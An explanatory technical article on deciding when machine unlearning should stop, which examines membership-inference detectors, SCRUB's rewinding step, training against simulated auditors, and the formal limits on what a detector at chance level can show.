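# Using membership inference to decide when machine unlearning should stop

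## When is unlearning finished?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on a million photographs, and one contributor later wants theirs taken out. Deleting the files leaves their influence in the model, because training has spread it across millions of numerical weights. Unlearning changes those weights, usually in many small steps, and somebody has to decide when to stop.

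### Deletion requests and the price of retraining

The best-known reason to unlearn is legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, lets people demand in certain cases that an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". Guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), applies this right to trained models as well as datasets, unless the model counts as anonymous. Other reasons have little to do with privacy. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), lists poisoned data, wrong labels and outdated data. For language models, *Negative Preference Optimization*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), adds copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon.

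The obvious remedy is to remove the examples and retrain from scratch. This works, but it costs about as much as the original training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense*, cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, cost more than $100 million. Requests also keep coming. CNIL gives an organisation one month to answer each request, extendable by two, and allows it to group several into one periodic retraining. It wants organisations to consider retraining unless the burden is disproportionate. The extent of that duty is disputed. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, contrast a legal argument that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining with CNIL's view that a very high cost may justify a refusal.

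### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The *forget set* contains the training examples to be removed, and the *retain set* contains those the model may keep. The *held-out set* contains examples the model never trained on, which show how it behaves on unseen data. The *original model* is the model before any unlearning. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because its training never included the forget set, researchers usually treat it as the standard for perfect forgetting.

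*Exact unlearning* guarantees a model that is statistically the same as a retrained one. One way to achieve this with less computation than full retraining is to split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the example. But Hayes and colleagues point out that each shard must be large enough to train a decent model, and that a batch of requests scattered over many shards can require as much computation as full retraining. The developer must also set this up before training, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

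*Approximate unlearning* starts from the finished original model and adjusts its weights until it is close to the retrained model (formal definitions quantify "close"). It takes much less compute than exact unlearning but generally comes without a guarantee. It also has no natural stopping point, because it can always take another step, while an exact method is finished once retraining ends.

### Running training backwards

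The standard way to train a classifier is to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which for an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct label. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Gradient descent nudges the weights, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss.

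*Gradient ascent* on the forget set takes the same steps with the sign reversed. The idea, as Zhang and colleagues explain it, is that raising the loss on the forget set should roughly undo the training that lowered it. Ascent alone tends to wreck the model, so most methods of this type keep training on the retain set at the same time. The combined quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big],$$

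with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how hard to push on forgetting. Work on image models knows this recipe as NegGrad+, and work on language models as gradient difference.

For example, the forget set might include a photograph of a horse. The losses in this example are invented but reasonable. The original model, which trained on the photograph, gives it a loss of 0.1. A retrained model, which trained on plenty of other horse photographs but not this one, would give it a loss of 1.4, which is the photograph's *target value*. If unlearning continues past that point, the loss might reach 6.

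| Moment | Loss | Probability given to "horse" | Strength of the next push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.1 | 90% | 0.10 |
| At the target value | 1.4 | 25% | 0.75 |
| If the process runs on | 6 | 0.25% | 0.998 |

The last column is $1-p$, the size of the gradient on the model's raw score for "horse". In ordinary training, $1-p$ shrinks towards zero once the model gets an example right, and the example stops affecting the weights. Under ascent, the gradient grows instead. It is smallest at the start, has grown more than sevenfold by the time the loss reaches 1.4, and stays near its maximum from then on. Nothing noticeable happens when the loss passes 1.4, the target value.

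Zhang and colleagues make the same point about whole models. Ascent may at first move the model towards the retrained one, but examples it has already unlearned keep producing gradients of constant size, so the model eventually diverges. They observed this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model has to forget the biographies of fictional authors. The match with the retrained model on the forget set improved very briefly and then collapsed, general ability dropped quickly to zero, and the model eventually produced gibberish.

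The retain term provides some resistance, but only against damage that shows up on the retain set, which doesn't include the horse photograph. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) reports that language models' weights still grow excessively under gradient difference, which combines the ascent and retain terms, and identifies the ascent term as the main cause.

Other methods use a forgetting loss that has little further effect once an example's probability is low. These methods tend to settle, but they seem to settle in the wrong place. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen unlearning methods on Llama 3 language models of three sizes. For each forgotten answer, they found the position where the model was least certain and measured how far the correct token led or trailed its strongest rival. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model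 settled while still favouring the correct answer more than a retrained model did. The one exception overshot the retrained model, but only by destroying the model's general ability. By their analysis, training for longer with the same objective would not have closed the gap. Their measure is a proxy, since it looks at only one position per answer. Still, a flat loss curve, which is a decent reason to stop ordinary training, looks like poor evidence that forgetting is complete.

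A stopping rule designed for one unlearning method may not work for another. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method that tracks a statistic on part of the forget set and stops when it falls low enough. Under gradient difference, another unlearning method, the same statistic barely moved from its starting value, so the rule would not have stopped the run early.

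### Guessing membership from the loss

The unlearning procedure doesn't indicate when it is finished, so developers look for an external signal, most commonly one from privacy research called *membership inference*. This means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, describe it as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to draw an example from the training set or from the general population, then gives the player the example and access to the model. The player has to guess which source the example came from.

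The simplest way to play uses the loss and one threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{guess "member" if } \ell(x,y) < \tau, \text{ and "non-member" otherwise.}$$

This *loss-threshold attack* works because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so members have lower losses on average. The rule is crude, but *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) cites earlier findings that an example's final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. The attack's success depends a good deal on overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Yeom and colleagues prove that if a player guesses "member" whenever the model classifies an example correctly, the player's true-positive rate minus false-positive rate equals the gap between training and test accuracy. They also show that a model can leak membership in other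 ways even when it generalises well.

To check on unlearning, a developer turns the game into a *detector*: mix forgotten examples with an equal number of held-out ones and see whether the test can separate them. With a threshold of 0.5, the horse photograph counts as a member at its original loss of 0.1 and as a non-member at 1.4. (It also counts as a non-member at 6, so this rule on its own cannot say whether the process has gone too far.)

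Detectors are usually scored by *balanced accuracy* or *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of forgotten and held-out examples. If a detector labels 120 of 200 forgotten examples as members and 120 of 200 held-out examples as non-members, it gets 240 of 400 right, or 60%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random forgotten example as more member-like than a random held-out one, so perfect separation gives 1. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.5, and a detector with either score is at *chance level*.

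Both scores are averages, so they can hide a large difference between how well an attack identifies members and how well it identifies non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and kept the other half as non-members. The loss-threshold attack reached 60% balanced accuracy. Yet it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which it labels as members with the most confidence, and right every time on the 1% with the highest losses. The attack could confidently identify pictures the model hadn't seen but not ones it had, and the second ability is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether traces of the forget set remain.

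Chance level is an appealing stopping signal because a retrained model has never seen the forget set. If the held-out set comes from the same source, a detector should do no better than guessing at telling the two apart. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, argue that forgetting should mean treating forgotten examples like ones the model has never seen, not simply doing worse on them. On that view, unlearning has to lower the detector's score from its level on the original model to chance.

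### Stopping too early, stopping too late

*Under-unlearning* means stopping while the forget set still influences the model. The harm falls on the person who asked for deletion, since private information about them may still be recoverable, and they will rarely be able to check.

*Over-unlearning* means continuing past the target value until forgotten examples look abnormal or the model performs worse. A worse model harms both its users and the company that sells it. People who never requested deletion can also lose privacy. Hayes and colleagues tested two leading unlearning algorithms and found that privacy leakage increased for more than half of the training examples that stayed in. Even the person who requested deletion may be exposed, because a loss of 6 on an ordinary picture of a horse is odd enough to suggest that someone had it removed.

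Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* that a model can suffer from both failures at once, keeping traces of the forget set while losing things it was supposed to keep. They use "over-unlearning" more narrowly, to mean harm to the retained data.

How much forgetting is too much also depends on why someone wants it. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, argue that no single definition of forgetting fits every use. For privacy, the error on the forget set should be as high as a retrained model's and no higher. For removing a bias, they want it as high as possible. Suppose the forget set consists of photographs of female doctors that somebody labelled "nurse". The developer wants the model never to give that answer again, and a loss of 6 on the label "nurse" is better than 1.4. A retrained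 model would be a poor standard here anyway, since it could have picked up the same habit from the retain set. (Their own method, SCRUB, aims for high error and adds a rewinding step for privacy cases.)

Some researchers would not call the bias case "unlearning". *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) reserves the word for procedures that bring a model close to one retrained without a precisely specified forget set, and treats changes to a model's behaviour as a different goal, however useful. The terminology matters less than the practical difference in when to stop. A developer who wants maximal error can continue until the retained abilities begin to suffer, which can be measured directly, whereas one who owes someone a deletion has to match the error of a model retrained without that person's data.

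### A target that nobody wants to compute

The horse photograph's 1.4 is by definition the loss that a retrained model would give it, but the purpose of approximate unlearning is to avoid training that model. Kurmanji and colleagues consider retraining once just to get the reference error, but reject the idea because it "would defeat the purpose of unlearning". In the laboratory, researchers do retrain small models, so they can check afterwards whether a method stopped in the right place. A company with a large model and a deletion request can't do this at a reasonable cost, and Grasshoff and colleagues find no standard mechanism for verifying an approximate deletion instead.

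Even if a company paid for one retraining run, it would get a slightly imprecise answer. Training involves chance, in the initial weights and the order of the data, so a second run might put the photograph at 1.2 or 1.7. Strictly speaking, the target is a distribution of values, and estimating it requires many retrained models.

Using a held-out set as the reference takes less compute than retraining the model without the forget set. It can show the average loss on unseen horse pictures under the current model, say 1.4, but not the loss a particular photograph would have got if the model had never trained on it. That loss might be 0.2 if the horse is standing side-on in a field and 3 if only its ears are in the frame. The held-out loss can also change during unlearning, since the steps that raise the loss on the forget set can raise it on unseen pictures too.

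## Stopping rules that use a membership-inference detector

A developer who can't afford a retrained model can use a membership-inference detector to decide when to stop. In outline:

1. Save a copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) at regular intervals, usually after each *epoch*, or full pass through the data.
2. At each checkpoint, run equal numbers of forgotten and held-out examples through the model and record a score for each one, such as its loss.
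3. Measure how well the detector tells the two groups apart from those scores.
4. Stop at the checkpoint where the result is closest to chance level, or go back to it later.

If $\text{AUC}_t$ is the detector's AUC at checkpoint $t$, the rule picks

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \left| \text{AUC}_t - 0.5 \right|.$$

The absolute value is easy to leave out, but it matters because the lowest AUC is not the best one. An AUC of 0.3 means that the detector usually ranks forgotten examples as *less* member-like than unseen ones. Anyone who notices this can reverse the ranking to get a detector with an AUC of 0.7.

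The readings are also noisy. With 100 forgotten and 100 held-out examples, a detector that guesses at random will land at least 3.5 percentage points away from 50% accuracy about a third of the time. Real deletion requests may involve far fewer examples. Kurmanji and colleagues removed ten pictures from the training data of a CIFAR-100 classifier (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and repeated the experiment ten times. On the retrained models, which had never seen the ten pictures, their attack's accuracy averaged 45% with a standard deviation of 19 points. If a developer uses readings this noisy to pick the best of thirty checkpoints, the choice will partly reflect chance, so it makes sense to set aside some forgotten and held-out examples for a final check.

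Developers can use the detector's signal in three ways. They can *halt* the run once the score is close enough to chance, which saves computation but doesn't show how the score would have changed later. They can let the run finish and *choose a checkpoint afterwards*, which takes more computation and storage but shows the score over the whole run. Or they can *train against the detector* by adding its success to the loss, so that each step pushes the score towards chance. The first two methods only select among models that the unlearning method would have produced anyway, whereas the third produces models optimised to beat the detector, which makes its score much harder to trust. All three also work on text, though with different detectors and thresholds.

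### SCRUB and the rewind

SCRUB, the method by Kurmanji and colleagues that aims for high error on the forget set, is an example of choosing a checkpoint afterwards. It starts with two copies of the original model. The *teacher* stays fixed, while the *student* learns to imitate the teacher on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set.

The difference between them on an input $x$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

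$$d(x) = \sum_k p_{\text{teacher}}(k \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(k \mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(k \mid x)},$$

where $k$ runs over the possible labels. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The student's weights $\theta$ should then minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[d(x)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[d(x)\big].$$

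The $\alpha$ term keeps the student close to the teacher on the retain set, and the $\gamma$ term is ordinary training on the same data. The last term pushes the two models apart on the forget set and, like gradient ascent, has no natural stopping point. For the horse photograph, if the other labels keep their relative shares, the divergence is about 0.95 when the student reaches the target value and about 5.1 when its probability for "horse" has fallen to 0.25%.

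Minimising all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between two kinds of steps. A *max-step* is an epoch of updates on the forget set that increases the divergence on that set. A *min-step* is an epoch on the retain set that repairs the damage. Many runs finish with a few extra min-steps. Max-steps alone ruined performance on retained and unseen data, while too few of them let the error on the forget set fall back.

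SCRUB alone is enough for removing a bias. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues add a rewinding procedure and call the result SCRUB+R. The developer first builds a validation set of held-out examples from the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only horses, so does the validation set. SCRUB then runs as usual and saves a checkpoint every epoch. The developer measures the last checkpoint's error on the validation set (the share of examples that the model labels wrongly), then goes back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

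The argument for this reference is that the last checkpoint has forgotten as much as it ever will. If it still labels unseen horses correctly, this should be because of what it learned from the retained horses, so its error on unseen horses should be close to a retrained model's error on the forgotten horses.

SCRUB+R compares error rates and doesn't run a separate attack, but it is closely related to the simplest detector of all, the one that guesses "member" whenever the model gets an example right. By the result of Yeom and colleagues, that detector's balanced accuracy is

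$$50\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{held-out error} - \text{forget error}),$$

so it is at chance level exactly when the two errors match. The following invented run, with a forget set of horse photographs, shows how the rules behave.

| Epoch | Forget error | Held-out error | Accuracy of guessing "member if correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 28% | 62% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% | 57% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% | 51% |
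| 4 | 46% | 31% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 68% | 34% | 33% |

SCRUB+R takes the 34% from epoch 5 as its reference and rewinds to epoch 3, where the forget error of 27% is closest to it. The generic rule also picks epoch 3, because the detector's accuracy there, 51%, is closest to chance. A developer who looked for the lowest accuracy would pick epoch 5. That is the worst choice in the table, because reversing the detector's guesses there gives 67% accuracy, which is higher than the detector's accuracy at epoch 1.

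### When unlearning makes the forget set easier to find

Something similar happened in a real experiment. Kurmanji and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and then had it forget 100 pictures from one class while keeping the rest of that class. They tested the result with what they call a basic attack. It trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the losses of some forgotten and held-out pictures of the same class, then measures its accuracy on others. These are averages over three runs:

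| Model | Forget error | Basic-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 65.33% |
| SCRUB | 71.67% | 78.00% |
| SCRUB+R | 19.33% | 58.67% |
| Retrained | 29.33% | 54.00% |

By this measure, SCRUB without rewinding was worse than no unlearning at all. The forget errors explain why. The retrained model, which had never seen the forgotten pictures, got 29% of them wrong, so that is a fair guess at the error on any unseen pictures of that class. The original model got every forgotten picture right. Guessing "member" whenever the model is correct would therefore score about (100 + 29)/2, or 65%, almost exactly what the attack scored.

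SCRUB pushed the forget error far past 29%, to 72%. The model then did so badly on the forgotten pictures that its errors helped identify them. Guessing "forgotten" whenever the model was wrong would score about (72 + 71)/2, or 71%. The actual attack did better, probably because the loss also measures how wrong the model is. The attack learns from examples whether high or low losses indicate a forgotten picture, so it could exploit abnormally high losses as easily as abnormally low ones.

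This estimate assumes that SCRUB did little harm to unseen pictures of the same class. That seems likely, since its error on the whole test set was 17.0%, against 17.4% for the original model. The similar test error is itself worrying, because a developer who looked only at test error and retain error (0.01%) would have seen no sign of a problem and no reason to go back.

The rewind fixed most of the problem but was imprecise. SCRUB+R had an average forget error of 19%, well below the retrained model's 29%, so on average it went back too far. The runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points across only three runs. This is probably partly because SCRUB needed only five rounds of alternating steps in this setting, which leaves few checkpoints to choose from. When the forget error jumps from 14% to 46% from one epoch to the next, the closest checkpoint is still 15 points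 from the 29% target. Saving checkpoints more often would be an easy remedy.

Rewinding helped most with small forget sets. If the model keeps thousands of other pictures of the class, a retrained model will get most of the forgotten ones right, and SCRUB can easily overshoot. If the forget set is the entire class, the retrained model gets 100% of it wrong, and no forget error can be too high. (The loss can still be.)

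### Assumptions behind the rule

These stopping rules need held-out data that closely match the forgotten data. Two experiments made a ResNet-18 forget a whole class of CIFAR-10, but they used different held-out pictures. Kurmanji and colleagues compared the forgotten class with unseen pictures of the same class, and their attack scored 49% on the retrained model. Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, compared a forgotten class with test pictures from other classes. Their attack scored 99% on the retrained model, as they expected, because the two groups showed different things. A developer who used that comparison as a stopping rule would never see the attack fall to chance level, however well the unlearning went.

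Matching the class may not be enough. Suppose the contributor from the first section took all of their horse photographs at one stable in winter. A held-out set of horses from around the world would differ in lighting and background, and a detector could respond to those differences even if the model had never seen the contributor's photographs. This could lead a developer to unlearn too much or too little. For example, if the stable photographs are unusually clear, a retrained model would do better on them than on the held-out set, so a developer who insisted on equal errors would unlearn too much.

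Another weakness of SCRUB+R is that its reference error comes from a model that unlearning has already altered. In the invented run, the held-out error rose from 28% to 34% because the max-steps made the model worse on horses in general. The rewind still selected epoch 3. But if the held-out error had reached 40% at the last checkpoint, the rewind would have selected epoch 4, which had the closest forget error at 46%, even though the model was much worse there on the forgotten horses than on unseen ones. The rewind therefore corrects less when a run does more damage. Comparing the forget and held-out errors within each checkpoint avoids this problem, though a damaged model can still pass if it does equally badly on both groups.

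A rewind also can't help if unlearning never got far enough. Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge this failure, which can happen because they tune SCRUB to avoid harming the rest of the model. Their results on Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities, include an arguably worse case. One small network originally got none of the 100 faces to be forgotten wrong, and the retrained version got only 0.33% wrong, because ten people are easy to tell apart. Judged by error rate, there was nothing to unlearn. SCRUB left the forget error at zero, and the rewind changed nothing. Yet the basic attack, which uses losses, still scored 57.7%, barely below its 59.0% on the original model and well above its 52.0% on the retrained one. When a model generalises this well, the error rate is too coarse to signal when to stop.

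Finally, the rule requires the unlearned and retrained models to agree only on average. Suppose a retrained model would mislabel three of ten forgotten photographs, the ones where only the horse's ears are visible. An unlearned model that instead mislabels three clear photographs has the same forget error, yet its outputs differ from the retrained model's on six of the ten. This could happen in practice because examples can be forgotten at different rates. Comparing the two averages can't reveal such mismatches, but a detector such as U-LiRA can, because it compares how likely each example's output would be if the model had unlearned that example with how likely it would be if the model had never seen it.

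### Training against a simulated auditor

If a detector's failure counts as success, it is tempting to skip the search through checkpoints and train the model to make the detector fail. Di and colleagues set this up as a Stackelberg game, a game in which one player moves first and knows that the other will respond as well as possible. The first player is the *unlearner*, which sets the model's weights $\theta$. The second is a simulated *auditor*, a classifier that looks at the model's outputs and tries to separate forgotten examples from test examples. The unlearner solves

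$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \alpha\, M\big(\theta, a^*(\theta)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on the retain set, $a^*(\theta)$ is the best auditor for the current model, and $M$ measures that auditor's success on examples kept out of its own training. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the auditor matters.

Each round begins with an ordinary training step on the retain set. The algorithm then collects the model's outputs on forgotten and test examples, trains a new auditor on them, and changes the weights in the direction that lowers the auditor's success. That direction is hard to calculate because changing the weights changes the outputs, which in turn changes the auditor trained on them. Di and colleagues use a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws the best straight boundary between two groups. The equations that define this boundary are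 simple enough to differentiate, so the algorithm can calculate how the boundary would move as the outputs change.

In one experiment, the task was to make a classifier forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. The auditor's final accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 50.7% on a retrained model and 55.0% after plain gradient ascent. Unlearning took about a minute and a half, a tenth of the time that retraining took. Test accuracy was 89.4%, lower than the retrained model's 92.9%.

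Di and colleagues base the game on an explicit assumption that the forget set's influence is gone if the attack can't distinguish that set from the test set. They argue that this is reasonable when a sophisticated attack fails, but a straight boundary isn't a very sophisticated attack. Their own figures also give a reason to doubt the assumption. The auditor's AUC was 0.513, near chance and almost the same as the 0.508 on the retrained model. But the distance between the losses of the forgotten and test pictures (the average amount by which one would have to shift the losses in one group to reproduce the other) was 0.156, about five times the 0.031 for the retrained model.

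Unlearning is pointless if it takes longer than retraining, which is also a practical reason to use a weak auditor. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the size of the auditor's problem, and Di and colleagues note that attacks based on neural networks are generally too slow for their purposes.

In *Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning*, Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use a neural network as the attacker. It takes as input the model's output, the correct label, and how much the output changes when random noise is added to the picture. They update the attacker and the model in turn, without calculating a perfect response each time. The model tended to evade the attacker by adjusting mainly its final layer, which turns internal features into probabilities, while the features still differed between forgotten and unseen pictures. So they added a term to the loss that pulls the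 features of the two groups together.

They then tested the model with a different, separately trained attack based on the model's confidence. After random forgetting on CIFAR-100, this attack classed 30% of the forgotten pictures as non-members, compared with 50% for a retrained model. On CIFAR-10 it was 8% against 14%. Even the retrained model's percentages are low because the attack takes most pictures for members, including ones that a model never saw. The unlearned model did far better than one that was only trained further on the retain set, which gave 6% on CIFAR-100 and 2% on CIFAR-10, but the attack still took more of the forgotten pictures for training data than it did with the retrained model.

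An auditor can also miss evidence of membership because it examines only the current model. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who queries the model before and after unlearning and compares the answers. A picture whose loss jumps from 0.1 to 1.4 stands out to this attacker, even if 1.4 is a normal loss. The paper's method trains against this attack, with a target of 0.5 for the attack's estimated probability of membership. The other two methods use auditors that see only the current model, so nothing pushes those methods to hide such a change.

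A developer who trains a model against one membership-inference detector needs a different detector to decide when to stop. The training is meant to reduce the first detector's accuracy to chance, and that would happen whether the model lost the information or still held it in a form the detector couldn't pick up. The second detector should preferably use other features of the model and fresh held-out examples.

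### Running the attack after every epoch

*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) reports the results of an attack run after every epoch for 30 epochs, whereas most evaluations run one only before and after unlearning. The study covers four datasets: CIFAR-10, a collection of face photographs called MUFAC, shopping records (Purchase-100) and hospital discharge records (Texas-100). The researchers trained a simple, an intermediate and a complex model on each dataset, then tested three methods of making each model forget 20% of its training data: plain gradient ascent (NegGrad), SCRUB, and SFTC, which continues training on the retain set while deliberately confusing the model about the forget set.

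To build the attack, the researchers trained five *shadow models*, stand-ins for the target models, on similar data so that they knew which examples were members. They then trained a classifier on the shadow models' outputs to tell members from non-members. To make membership detectable, they deliberately overfit the target models, training them until training accuracy was about 30 points above test accuracy.

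Many of the attack-accuracy curves did not fall smoothly. The clearest example is SCRUB on the simple Purchase-100 model, where accuracy on the forget set dropped to 0.50 as soon as unlearning began, then climbed to about 0.54 by epoch 30. On the simple MUFAC model, accuracy stayed at 0.90 for almost half the run, fluctuated sharply after epoch 13, and settled near 0.65. With SCRUB on the complex Texas-100 model, accuracy rose slightly for 15 epochs before it fell. A developer who tested only the final model would have missed these changes, and one who stopped at the first good reading could have mistaken a temporary dip for lasting improvement.

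Tsiolakis and colleagues conclude that developers should run the attack at every epoch to find the best stopping point before over-unlearning harms the model. For Purchase-100, they suggest stopping at the dip in attack accuracy, around epoch 2. This seems doubtful, because accuracy on the *retain* set, which the model was not supposed to forget, fell to 0.50 at the same time. More likely, the first updates disturbed the model's outputs so much that the attack stopped working on any data, then worked again as the model recovered. The intermediate MUFAC model is an even clearer case. The attack's accuracy was about 0.50 on both sets before unlearning started, so a rule that stops at chance accuracy would have stopped before any unlearning took place.

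Both cases suggest adding a simple control to the generic rule by also running the detector on the retain set. If it can't detect examples that the model trained on and was supposed to keep, its failure to detect the forget examples isn't evidence of forgetting.

The control would also help with the most interesting example from Tsiolakis and colleagues, gradient ascent on the simple MUFAC model. The attack's score began at about 0.90 on both sets. By epoch 29 it had fallen to 0.478 on the forget set, close to chance, but also to 0.65 on the retain set, which they read as a sign that the model was partly broken. They would have preferred to stop at epoch 22, when the score was still 0.90 on the retain set and 0.75 on the forget set. This compromise between forgetting and damage leaves the forget score well above chance, and a person who had asked for deletion might reasonably object to it.

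With SFTC on the complex CIFAR-10 model, the forget score fell from 0.50 to about 0.40, while the retain score rose from 0.42 to nearly 0.90. Tsiolakis and colleagues count the fall as successful erasure, though they warn that the rise makes the retained examples easier to identify. Whether a forget score of 0.40 is good depends on which of the study's two definitions applies. The text defines the score as the share of the forget set that the attack still identifies as training data. The right target is then the share of unseen examples that the attack mistakes for members, which could be 0.40 or 0.10 and need not be 0.50. The formula instead gives the share of correct guesses across forgotten and unseen examples. In that case 0.50 is chance, and at 0.40, reversing the guesses would make 60% of them correct.

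The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each unlearning step. Tsiolakis and colleagues searched over many learning rates and kept the ones that gave the best defence against the attack, so they used the attack to help choose the runs as well as to score them. They plot the curves without a retrained model for comparison, so the plots don't show whether any of the suggested stopping points is right. There is still a strong case for measuring at every epoch, because one can't tell a lasting fall from a dip with a single reading, and the extra readings take little compute when the attack only needs the model's outputs.

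## What a detector at chance level shows and does not show

A developer who runs a detector at every epoch may find a checkpoint where the detector does no better than guessing. Successful unlearning would produce this result, but so could a poor detector, a badly matched held-out set or luck. To judge how strong this evidence is, it helps to define successful unlearning strictly and work out what the definition implies for detectors.

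### From a guarantee to a limit on detectors

Training and unlearning both involve chance, so the definition compares probabilities. Let $U$ be a model produced by training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set, and let $R$ be a retrained model. By the definition that Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, use, a method achieves *$(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning* if, for every forget set and every collection $O$ of possible models,

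$$\Pr[U \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in O] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U \in O] + \delta.$$

The form comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely an outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the two procedures are statistically identical, which is exact unlearning. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

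Since $O$ can be any collection, it can be all the models that some test labels "unlearned". Let $p$ be the probability that the test gives this label to an unlearned model, and $q$ the probability that it gives it to a retrained one. The definition then requires

$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} q + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - q \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - p) + \delta.$$

Adding the two and rearranging gives a limit on the test's balanced accuracy:

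$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q) \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

No test can beat this limit, however much computation it uses.

A stopping rule relies on a slightly different test, which looks at one model and tries to tell forgotten examples from held-out ones. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two horse photographs the model trains on and then unlearns, while the other stays held out. Either way, the result should be within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, which trained on neither. The two possible unlearned models can therefore differ from each other by up to $2\varepsilon$. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use this doubling in their audits, and it works cleanly only when $\delta$ is zero. In that case the limits on balanced accuracy are:

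| $\varepsilon$ | Unlearned model or retrained model? | Forgotten example or held-out example? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% |

So a guarantee with a small $\varepsilon$ forces every detector close to chance, while one with an $\varepsilon$ of 3 rules out almost nothing.

### Why the reasoning does not run backwards

The definition limits every possible detector, including ones that nobody has built, and a developer has a reading from only one. Rearranging the first inequality shows how little that reading can establish:

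$$\varepsilon \ge \log\frac{p - \delta}{q}.$$

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, estimates $\varepsilon$ from a detector's error rates. If a test labels 60% of unlearned models and 40% of retrained ones "unlearned", and $\delta$ is zero, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.41. If it labels half of each "unlearned", then $\varepsilon$ is at least zero, which is true of every method, including one that does nothing. A single detector can therefore show that $\varepsilon$ is large, but not that it is small.

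For example, suppose the held-out horse photographs all have losses close to 1.4, while half of the forgotten ones have a loss of 0.2 and the other half 2.6. The loss-threshold detector ranks half of the forgotten photographs as more member-like than the held-out ones and half as less member-like, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. But a detector that labels a photograph "forgotten" whenever its loss is more than 1 away from 1.4 is right every time. Hayes and colleagues conclude more generally that when an attack is far from the best possible one, its failure is weak evidence that unlearning succeeded.

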